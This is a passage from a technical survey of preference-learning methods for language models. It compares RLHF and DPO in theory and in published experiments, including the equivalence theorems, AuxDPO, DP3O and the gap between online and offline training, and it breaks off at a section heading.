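UPO clearly improves on the KTO loss it builds on. It is also safer than supervised fine-tuning, but its gains in quality and reading level are within or close to the margins of error. DPO and KTO did worse than the models they started from, partly because the Pythia versions often produced answers five to ten times too long. UPO's extra term rewards imitation of the dataset, so some of its advantage over DPO and KTO may come from imitation rather than from the designer's scores.

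The safety classifier and reading formula served as both training rewards and evaluation metrics. The results therefore show that UPO can raise the scores it optimizes, but not that the text became safer or clearer, since a policy can learn to score well on a measure without meeting the goal behind it.

Even with a formula for each goal, someone has to decide how much each goal counts. Badrinath and colleagues gave safety a weight of 0.95 and readability 0.05 "given their relative importance". Under those weights, lowering the reading level from ninth grade to fourth adds as much to the reward as a safety improvement of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A teacher might disagree with that weighting, and the easiest way to find out would be to train two models with different weights and ask the teacher which one is better.

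## When the two routes give the same model and when they do not

In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy. This result assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution and that training finds the exact optimum. Theorists have since worked out how far the result holds for real networks trained on a limited number of comparisons.

### The equivalence theorem

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO return the same policy under three conditions:

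1. The reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards. (A policy expresses a reward through the log-probabilities it gives to responses.)
2. Training finds the exact optimum, both when it fits the comparisons and when RLHF tunes the policy.
3. Out of all conceivable policies, the ones that fit the comparisons best are ones the network can represent. Theorists call this realizability.

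The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any choice of pairs. To see why, suppose $\hat r$ is the reward that best fits the comparisons. Since the policy can express the same rewards, $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of some policy $\hat\pi$, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO minimizes the same loss over the same set of rewards, so it finds $\hat\pi$ directly. RLHF puts $\hat r$ into the KL-penalized objective, which then simplifies:

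$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi\big)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\pi$ equals $\hat\pi$.

This version of the argument doesn't use realizability. Swamy and colleagues need it because they define the policy's rewards as log-probabilities alone, without dividing by the reference model's probabilities. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use DPO's implicit rewards and prove the equivalence without realizability. The essential requirements are therefore matching sets of rewards and exact optimization.

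Real systems rarely meet that requirement. Even a reward model built from the policy's own network can represent rewards that the policy's implicit reward cannot, because it can assign any number to a finished response. The implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over tokens, and the next-token probabilities in those ratios must add up to 1 at every step. The networks can also differ in size. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenAI tuned its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

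Exact optimization is just as rare. Developers stop DPO early on purpose, and PPO fell short of the optimum even in the film-review experiment. The theory also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that Swamy and colleagues consider unreasonable when developers pool comparisons from different people.

The theorem makes it harder to explain why RLHF would ever do better than training directly on the comparisons, since neither the reward model nor sampling from the policy adds information beyond the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues suggest that online training often does better in practice because a simple reward model is easier to learn than a good policy.

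### Which network is too weak?

Shi and colleagues study the case where one or both networks are too limited. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, and judge each policy by the KL-penalized objective with the true reward.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
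| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

One small example shows how a weak policy network favors RLHF. Suppose a prompt has two good responses with a reward of 1 and a bad response with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number $x$, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to

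$$e^{x/2},\quad e^{-x/2},\quad 1$$

The policy can make the bad response rare only by putting nearly all the probability on one of the good ones, which requires a large positive or negative $x$. RLHF does this. With the true reward and $\beta=0.1$, its objective is highest at $x$ of about $\pm 20$, where the bad response has a probability of about 0.005%.

DPO leaves $x$ at zero. Both good responses beat the bad one equally often, so any change in $x$ that improves the fit to one of those comparisons worsens the fit to the other by at least as much. Annotators are also evenly split between the two good responses, which again favors $x=0$. The policy therefore still gives the bad response a third of the time, for any $\beta$. Its objective value is 0.67, compared with 0.89 for RLHF.

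Collecting new comparisons doesn't necessarily help DPO. In a numerical version of this example, Shi and colleagues found that online DPO reached the same poor solution as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective. Since online DPO and RLHF both had access to new samples, RLHF's advantage here comes from keeping the reward separate from the policy.

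The example can also be reversed, so that the policy can be any distribution but the reward model must score the bad response exactly halfway between the two good ones. The reward model then fits the preferences best by giving all three responses the same score. Since every policy now earns the same reward, RLHF returns the reference model, while DPO finds the best policy.

When the reward model and the policy network are both too weak but can express the same rewards, RLHF and standard DPO return the same flawed policy. Online DPO can beat both, because it fits the comparisons most closely for the responses the policy currently gives. An RLHF developer could get some of the same benefit by collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model.

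If the two networks can express different rewards, the outcome can depend on luck. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the reward model can express only a single reward, which wrongly ranks one good response above the other, with the bad response in between. RLHF still beats DPO because the mistaken reward makes the policy favor one good response, which happens to reduce the bad response's probability from 33% to 24%.

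A more flexible reward model can also hurt. In another construction, RLHF loses because its reward model exaggerates the gap between good and bad responses, which moves the policy too far. But the margin is only about 0.000005 on an objective of 0.89. These proofs show that either method can win, but not how often or by how much.

### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, with prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output layer. They ran every setup with three random seeds.

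RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy.

With two strong networks, RLHF gained a clear advantage over DPO as the researchers increased the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 to 4. DPO uses rewards only through preference probabilities, which level off when the gap between two rewards is large. Doubling the gap from 4 to 8 barely changes the data, since it raises agreement among annotators only from 98% to 99.97%. Both methods still have the same optimum, but DPO approaches it less directly.

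These tests used nonstandard versions of both methods. DPO was always online, and RLHF used the squared loss from *REBEL* on new samples instead of PPO. Because both methods trained on fresh responses with a pairwise loss, the comparison helps isolate the effect of a separate reward model.

The quality of the feedback still differed. In the strong-reward runs, RLHF used the true reward. In the weak-reward runs, it used a reward model that the researchers had trained on the dataset's existing comparisons. DPO, meanwhile, received preference probabilities calculated from the true reward for every new pair, so some of its advantage in those runs may come from better feedback. A developer who relies on human annotators would have to pay them to label the new pairs.

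### Why a policy has more to learn

A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose one token at a time. The best probability for a token $y_t$, given the prompt and the tokens so far, is

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta}$$

For the last token, the value $q^*$ is the reward of the response. For an earlier token, it depends on what could come next:

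$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\big]$$

Here $s$ is the next token, sampled from the reference model. Each token's value thus combines the reward with the reference model's habits.

Suppose a model can start its answer to a mathematics problem with "Let" or "The", and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. After "Let", the reference model writes out the steps and gets the answer right 90% of the time. After "The", it guesses and is right 10% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the values of the two opening words are

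$$\log(0.9e+0.1)\approx0.93\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log(0.1e+0.9)\approx0.16$$

The best policy therefore slightly more than doubles the odds of "Let" over "The". A reward model doesn't have to encode any of this, because it only has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If a different reference model did better after "The", the two values would swap, but the reward would stay the same.

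Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too weak for its task. This would help explain why developers can get acceptable results with a small reward model but not with a small policy.

The policy in RLHF also has to learn these token values, but it can learn them from as many sampled responses as the developer can generate and score. Standard DPO has to learn them from the annotators' comparisons alone.

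### How many comparisons each method needs

This difference can matter even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which $d$ features describe each token but only $k$ of them affect the reward of the first. They measure the average squared error in the predicted reward gaps between paired responses. With $n$ comparisons, the error is

$$\text{at most of order }\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}\ \text{ for reward learning,}\qquad\text{at least of order }\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

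Most features don't matter, so the reward model benefits from a training penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. DPO can't benefit in the same way because the value of the first token also depends on how the reference model continues, which can involve all $d$ features.

Ignoring constants, the reward-learning bound is smaller only when

$$n<\frac{d^2}{k\log d}$$

The DPO bound also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d$. For a task with 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, the separation therefore runs from roughly 1,000 comparisons to 14,500:

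| Comparisons | Bound for reward learning | Bound for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 14,500 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

Beyond 14,500 comparisons, the theorem no longer shows an advantage for RLHF. The last row does not mean that DPO is better with more data, because the figure for reward learning is only an upper limit, and ordinary reward fitting without the penalty also achieves an error of order $d/n$.

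RLHF's guaranteed advantage covers a narrower range of sample sizes when the bounds are on the quality of the final policy. The bound for RLHF is then proportional to the fourth root of $k\log d/n$, while the bound for DPO is still proportional to $d/n$. In the same example, again ignoring constants, this advantage ends at about 2,400 comparisons.

The proof also assumes that the learner knows the second token's weights but not the reference model's contribution to the first token. In principle, someone with access to the reference model could calculate that contribution and penalize only departures from it, which would give DPO the same benefit from having few relevant features. Standard DPO does not do this, so the theorem describes a weakness of the usual method more than a limit on all direct methods.

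Shi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on GPT-2-large, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons labeled for either safety or overall quality. As the amount of data shrank, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This supports the direction of the theory's prediction, but the test covered only the learned rewards, not the answers of a policy trained on them.

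### When the choice of pairs decides the outcome

More data doesn't help DPO if its policy can't express the true reward. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then settles for the closest reward it can express, and that "closest" depends on which pairs the annotators compared. For a single prompt, DPO finds

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \sum_{a,a'}n_{a,a'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{a,a'}\,\|\,p^r_{a,a'}\big)$$

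where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the policy can express, $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $a$ and $a'$, $p^*$ is the true preference probability and $p^r$ is the one implied by $r$. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, DPO sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs to fit common ones.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has the same form as in Shi and colleagues' example, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can make B more likely only by making A less likely. At the start, $\theta=0$ and the average reward is 1.0.

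Suppose the dataset has 5 comparisons of A with B, 5 of B with C, and 50 of A with C. The reported results match $\beta=1$, for which the implicit rewards of A, B and C are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0. A's true reward is 1 point higher than C's, so $\theta=1$ best fits the 50 comparisons between them. A negative $\theta$ fits the 10 comparisons that involve B better, but these are outnumbered five to one. The DPO loss is lowest at $\theta=0.40$, which makes B the least likely response even though it is the best.

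| Comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Method | A (second-best) | B (best) | C (worst) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.969 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO-Positive | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.969 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | 30% | 37% | 33% | 1.03 |

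The annotators in this example made no mistakes. The calculation uses exact preference probabilities, so multiplying all the counts by a million would give the same policy. With balanced counts, DPO favors the best response and the average reward rises.

RLHF with an accurate reward model can't reduce the average reward below the reference model's. The reference model has no KL penalty, so another policy scores higher on the RLHF objective only if its gain in reward exceeds its penalty. Solving the objective exactly for this example with $\beta=1$ gives a policy that chooses B with a probability of 67% and has an average reward of 1.42.

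The two methods differ more when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta=0.1$ and the unbalanced data, DPO would choose A 98% of the time, while RLHF would almost always choose B.

The example is deliberately extreme, since its model has only one weight and a language model has billions. But datasets do compare some kinds of response much more often than others. Gopalan and colleagues also show that collecting a wide range of responses isn't enough, since the reference model in their example already gives every response an equal chance.

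### AuxDPO and the large-β assumption

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives DPO extra variables to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. It adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)\Big)$$

Unrestricted offsets could fit every comparison by themselves, leaving the policy nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that could be added to the reward without changing the policy that RLHF produces. Near the reference model, this means the average of $\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the reference model's responses must be zero.

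In the three-response example, this condition requires A and B to have the same offset. The true rewards then split into a part that the policy can express and an allowed offset:

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$$

With this split, the model fits all three comparisons perfectly, so their counts no longer affect the result. AuxDPO gives $\theta=-0.5$ with either dataset, for an average reward of 1.20.

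That is better than DPO but below the 1.42 of exact RLHF, because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that holds when $\beta$ is large. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy so close to the reference model that its implicit rewards change almost linearly with its weights. Gopalan and colleagues prove that increasing $\beta$ can make the error arbitrarily small. The error is already noticeable in this example at $\beta=1$, and developers often use 0.1 or less. DPO's failure doesn't depend on the approximation, since the results above come from the exact loss.

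When a network has far more weights than the dataset has responses, the condition on the offsets usually has only one exact solution, setting them all to zero, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, the implementation therefore penalizes violations within each batch and keeps the offsets from going to zero, so the theory describes this version only loosely.

AuxDPO still did well in experiments. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, after training on either UltraFeedback or separate MMLU-Pro questions. The untuned model scored 25.4%.

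| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

In separate tests of how well the models ranked pairs of responses, AuxDPO's lead over DPO was particularly large when only a few of the weights were trainable. This fits the theory, because a policy with fewer trainable weights can express fewer rewards. AuxDPO also needs more memory. On most of the GPUs, training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 82 gibibytes with AuxDPO and 29 with DPO.

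The experiments show that the offsets can improve on DPO. They did not include RLHF, so they do not show that AuxDPO reproduces what RLHF would have learned.

### Does the best policy have to favor the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition. In every training pair, the RLHF-optimal policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is not guaranteed, because the best policy also depends on the reference model:

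$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the earlier example, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 50%. If the reward gap is 1 and $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the ratio of preferred to rejected probability by about 2.7, which still leaves the rejected response about 18 times as likely.

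Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods give different results in such cases. The DPO loss for a pair keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so DPO pushes the ratio up without limit, while RLHF stops at the value above.

This argument applies to pairs with unanimous labels. On those pairs, both DPO and an unregularized reward model push the reward gap between the two responses up without limit, whether or not the condition holds. When annotators disagree, the two methods have the same finite target. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendix that DPO's algebra works with or without the condition, and Shi and colleagues prove the equivalence without it when both networks are expressive enough.

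The condition is better understood as a test of whether the optimum shared by RLHF and DPO favors the response people prefer. When the condition fails, both methods can produce the same policy, one that favors the rejected response.

Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and $\beta=0.1$, the condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback. When they deliberately created bad reference models by fine-tuning Llama on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, the failure rate rose to 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%, respectively.

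These rates probably overstate the problem. The reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward gap divided by $\beta$ averaged 0.20. The total log-probability of a long text depends heavily on its length and exact wording, so the measure often reflects which response is shorter.

The average reward gap was also only 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose the better response 50.5% of the time, so the scores are probably on a different scale from the one the formula requires. If the log-ratios were roughly normally distributed, a more plausible gap of 1 would reduce the failure rate from 45.5% to about 37%, which is still a substantial share of the data.

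To fix this, Yang and colleagues proposed Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the preferred response has to gain more probability relative to the rejected one. With the bad reference models, CPO won 24–28% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, against 15–17% for DPO. CPO still did worse with these models than with the original reference model, where it won 34% under the same judge. Yang and colleagues did not run RLHF from the bad reference models, so the results do not show whether it would have recovered better than DPO.

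## Experiments that compare the two routes

In theory, either route can perform better, depending on which network is too weak and which pairs the annotators compared. Researchers have compared the two experimentally since 2024. The first large studies compared complete pipelines, and later ones changed one part while keeping most of the pipeline fixed.

### DPO against PPO

By early 2024, models trained with DPO scored very well on academic benchmarks, but OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this discrepancy. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them as preferred or rejected, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

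The table shows their main results. The first three columns are for Llama 2 7B on two sets of human comparisons, HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. The last two are for a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. Reward models that played no part in training scored the dialogue answers.

| Method | HH-RLHF reward | SafeRLHF, safe answers | SafeRLHF, helpfulness | APPS, introductory problems solved | CodeContests problems solved |
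|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

PPO performs best in almost every test. On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO closes more than 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. It keeps DPO's loss function but trains on new responses labeled by a reward model, so much of PPO's advantage on this dataset must come from the new responses or the reward model. When GPT-4 compared answers directly, PPO won 42% of comparisons against DPO and lost 30%. Against iterative DPO, it won 36% and lost 28%. The rest were ties.

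In the coding comparison, PPO and DPO also received different feedback. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. On CodeContests, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one pass the model wrote meaningless fragments and scored zero. That score suggests that training broke down, so it is weak evidence of what a model can learn from comparisons. When Matrenok and colleagues ran DPO on a model's own LeetCode solutions, the share of tests passed rose by about nine percentage points.

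PPO also needed careful engineering. With a batch size of 64, a standard implementation solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, using larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%.

DPO was sensitive to its training data. On SafeRLHF, a model tuned on unrelated instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Supervised training on safe answers before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it further to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. PPO reached 99.5% without any of these changes.

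Xu and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to responses missing from the preference data. Suppose the only comparison ranks A above B. The DPO loss is at its lowest whenever B has a probability of zero, even if the policy gives A 10% and an unseen response C the other 90%. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model in the simulation also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO samples from the policy during training, so its KL penalty applies to the responses the policy generates.

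### The same labels for both methods

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets with human or synthetic labels. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, on each dataset with each method, then tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs used for DPO and took prompts from the same dataset.

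| Dataset | DPO, average score | PPO, average score |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. It gained 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, and lost 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe on average. The PPO models may have scored higher in reasoning because they were much more likely to work through a problem step by step.

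The choice of data mattered far more than the switch from DPO to PPO. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the untuned model scored 56.8. How the scores given to answers were turned into pairs mattered as much as the switch to PPO. UltraFeedback has an overall score for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Choosing the preferred answer in each pair by the average of the separate scores gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the overall score.

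Better reward models usually didn't help PPO much. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion parameters. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers, the larger one nearly doubled the improvement over the untuned model, from 5.8 to 10.3 points. When used for PPO, it raised the average score from 62.2 to only 62.8, mostly through better results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another reward model scored much higher than the original on RewardBench (79.8 against 61.0) but produced a slightly worse policy.

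PPO can also use prompts that have no labeled answers. With the large reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mix did not improve the overall average. With a Llama 3 model, it lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the score before preference training.

The study equalized the labels, but PPO's 0.7-point advantage could still come from the reward model, the loss or the fresh responses.

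### Keeping the loss and changing the responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed one of the differences by using the IPO loss throughout. Swamy and colleagues later did the same with DPO. The table shows what still differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Policy loss | Training responses | Source of labels |
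|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | DPO or PPO | Fixed or fresh | People, or a reward model |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContests | DPO or PPO | Fixed or fresh | Dataset labels, or tests |
| Ivison and colleagues | DPO or PPO | Fixed or fresh | Dataset labels, or a reward model |
| Tang and colleagues | IPO | Fixed or fresh | A large judge model, or a smaller model trained on its labels |
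| Swamy and colleagues | DPO | Fixed, or one new batch | People, or a reward model |

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge answers, treated its judgments as the truth, and used it to relabel four public datasets. For offline IPO, they trained the policy directly on these labels. For online IPO, they first trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge pairs of fresh responses from the policy, which also had 770 million parameters. The online labels were therefore less accurate, and they also tuned the offline runs more thoroughly.

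Online training still did better. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, its policies generally won more comparisons, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. The policies from both methods eventually got worse as training continued.

Online training may do better because it includes more varied responses. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. Shuffling them slightly did no harm. So variety alone doesn't explain the gap, and it seems to matter that the policy trains on responses close to those it would currently generate.

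Training on better responses did not help either. Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the responses of the final online policies, which won most of their comparisons, and had the judge model label it. A policy trained on this dataset barely improved on the starting model. Training on responses that resembled the starting model's output worked better, even though those responses were worse answers.

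Each policy also served as a judge, picking the response with the higher implicit reward. Offline policies picked the right response in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs, whereas online policies stayed slightly below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better answers. Offline training taught policies to classify a fixed set of pairs, which was the objective of its loss, but this skill did not carry over to writing. The gap between online and offline policies also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that did not contrast two responses.

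### Why would new samples help?

Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is essential. Swamy and colleagues find this puzzling because new samples add no information about people's preferences.

They tested several explanations on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same supervised model and trained on the same roughly 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. They sampled only once, before training, so their "online" method is a single round of iterative DPO. All hyperparameters matched those of offline DPO.

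GPT-4o preferred the online summaries. One online round starting from the supervised model had a win rate about 10–12 points higher than offline DPO, and the gap stayed roughly constant with less preference data. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The online policy trained for longer | Match the number of training steps, including a second pass of offline DPO | Online still ahead |
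| GPT-4o happens to favor online summaries | Measure how well each policy fits the human comparisons, with a KL penalty | Online still ahead |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Add new posts, nearly tripling the online data | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train everything on pairs from the supervised model alone | An online round still improves the offline DPO policy |
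| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | Use each kind of reward to pick the best of many samples | Reward models do better, but they are also more accurate on familiar responses |

The last result itself needs explaining, because the reward model and the policy learned from identical pairs. Swamy and colleagues also considered whether offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. They argue against this explanation because offline and online DPO used the same loss and the same $\beta$. This argument is weaker than the tests in the table, since the DPO loss constrains only the responses it trains on, and in online DPO those are responses the policy is likely to write.

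The test with pairs from the supervised model is also less decisive than it looks. An online round starting from that model did only about as well as offline DPO, but Tang and colleagues' explanation would predict this, because the offline data consisted of the starting policy's own samples.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues instead favor the explanation that, for many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. Once a reward model has learned a simple rule for judging answers, online training only has to look for policies that do well by that rule. This explanation can hold even if the reward model and the policy are the same size, as long as training tends to find simple functions first.

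Summarization seems to have such a gap. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked its best summary nearly as well as ones the same size as the policy, and much larger ones were hardly better.

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers created two tasks of this kind. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. An online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about one point.

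The second task kept summaries at their usual length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary in the same order. Judging summaries perfectly would require the reference summary for each post, and a model with access to that reference could copy it. An online round gave no improvement here either. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

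These are good tests because the prediction could have failed. The ROUGE-L result is particularly informative because an online round didn't help there, though it improved the offline DPO policy in the earlier test with GPT-4o's labels. The offline pairs came from the supervised model's samples in both tests, so if fresh samples were valuable in themselves, they should have helped in both. The two-word result may have another explanation, since GPT-4o's pairs may already have covered most of the short summaries the policy was likely to write.

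### How much does the reward model explain?

More recent experiments try to separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the new samples. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained Pythia models on HH-RLHF prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model in place of human judgment. The explicit preference model, a Bradley–Terry reward model, and the DPO policy started from the same checkpoint and used the same data.

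The explicit reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward and was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. The researchers suggest that the implicit reward is too flexible, and a model that easily fits noise needs more data to learn the real pattern. When they flipped preference labels at random, the DPO policy could memorize them completely, while the explicit model stayed at chance.

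Their method, DP3O, gives DPO the explicit model's judgments without any new responses. If that model thinks the labeled winner $y_w$ is better with probability $\hat p$, DP3O trains the policy's own preference probability, $p_\theta$, toward a mixture of $\hat p$ and the original label:

$$\mathcal{L}=-t\log p_\theta-(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta),\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary DPO, under which the gap in implicit reward has to grow forever when each pair has a single label. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.7$, the target $t$ is 0.85, so the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.7.

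The table shows how often the 2.8-billion-parameter policies won, averaged over comparisons with the supervised model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset. The last two columns give results for policies trained with 30% or 45% of the labels reversed.

| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
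| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closes half the gap between DPO and the third round of iterative DPO. The remaining difference of nearly five points suggests that new responses still help, although Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O and iterative DPO as comparable. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train and iterative DPO took 2.67. Softening every label by the same amount made DPO worse, so the explicit model's estimates for individual pairs seem to matter. Using an implicit preference model to supply the estimates also gave worse results.

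Iterative DPO needed all three rounds to overtake offline DPO. It also depends heavily on its preference model, because training on new samples passes that model's errors, as well as its correct judgments, on to the policy. With 45% of the labels reversed, the preference model was so unreliable that each round made the policy worse, and the final policy won far less often than one trained offline.

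### Equal tuning for offline methods

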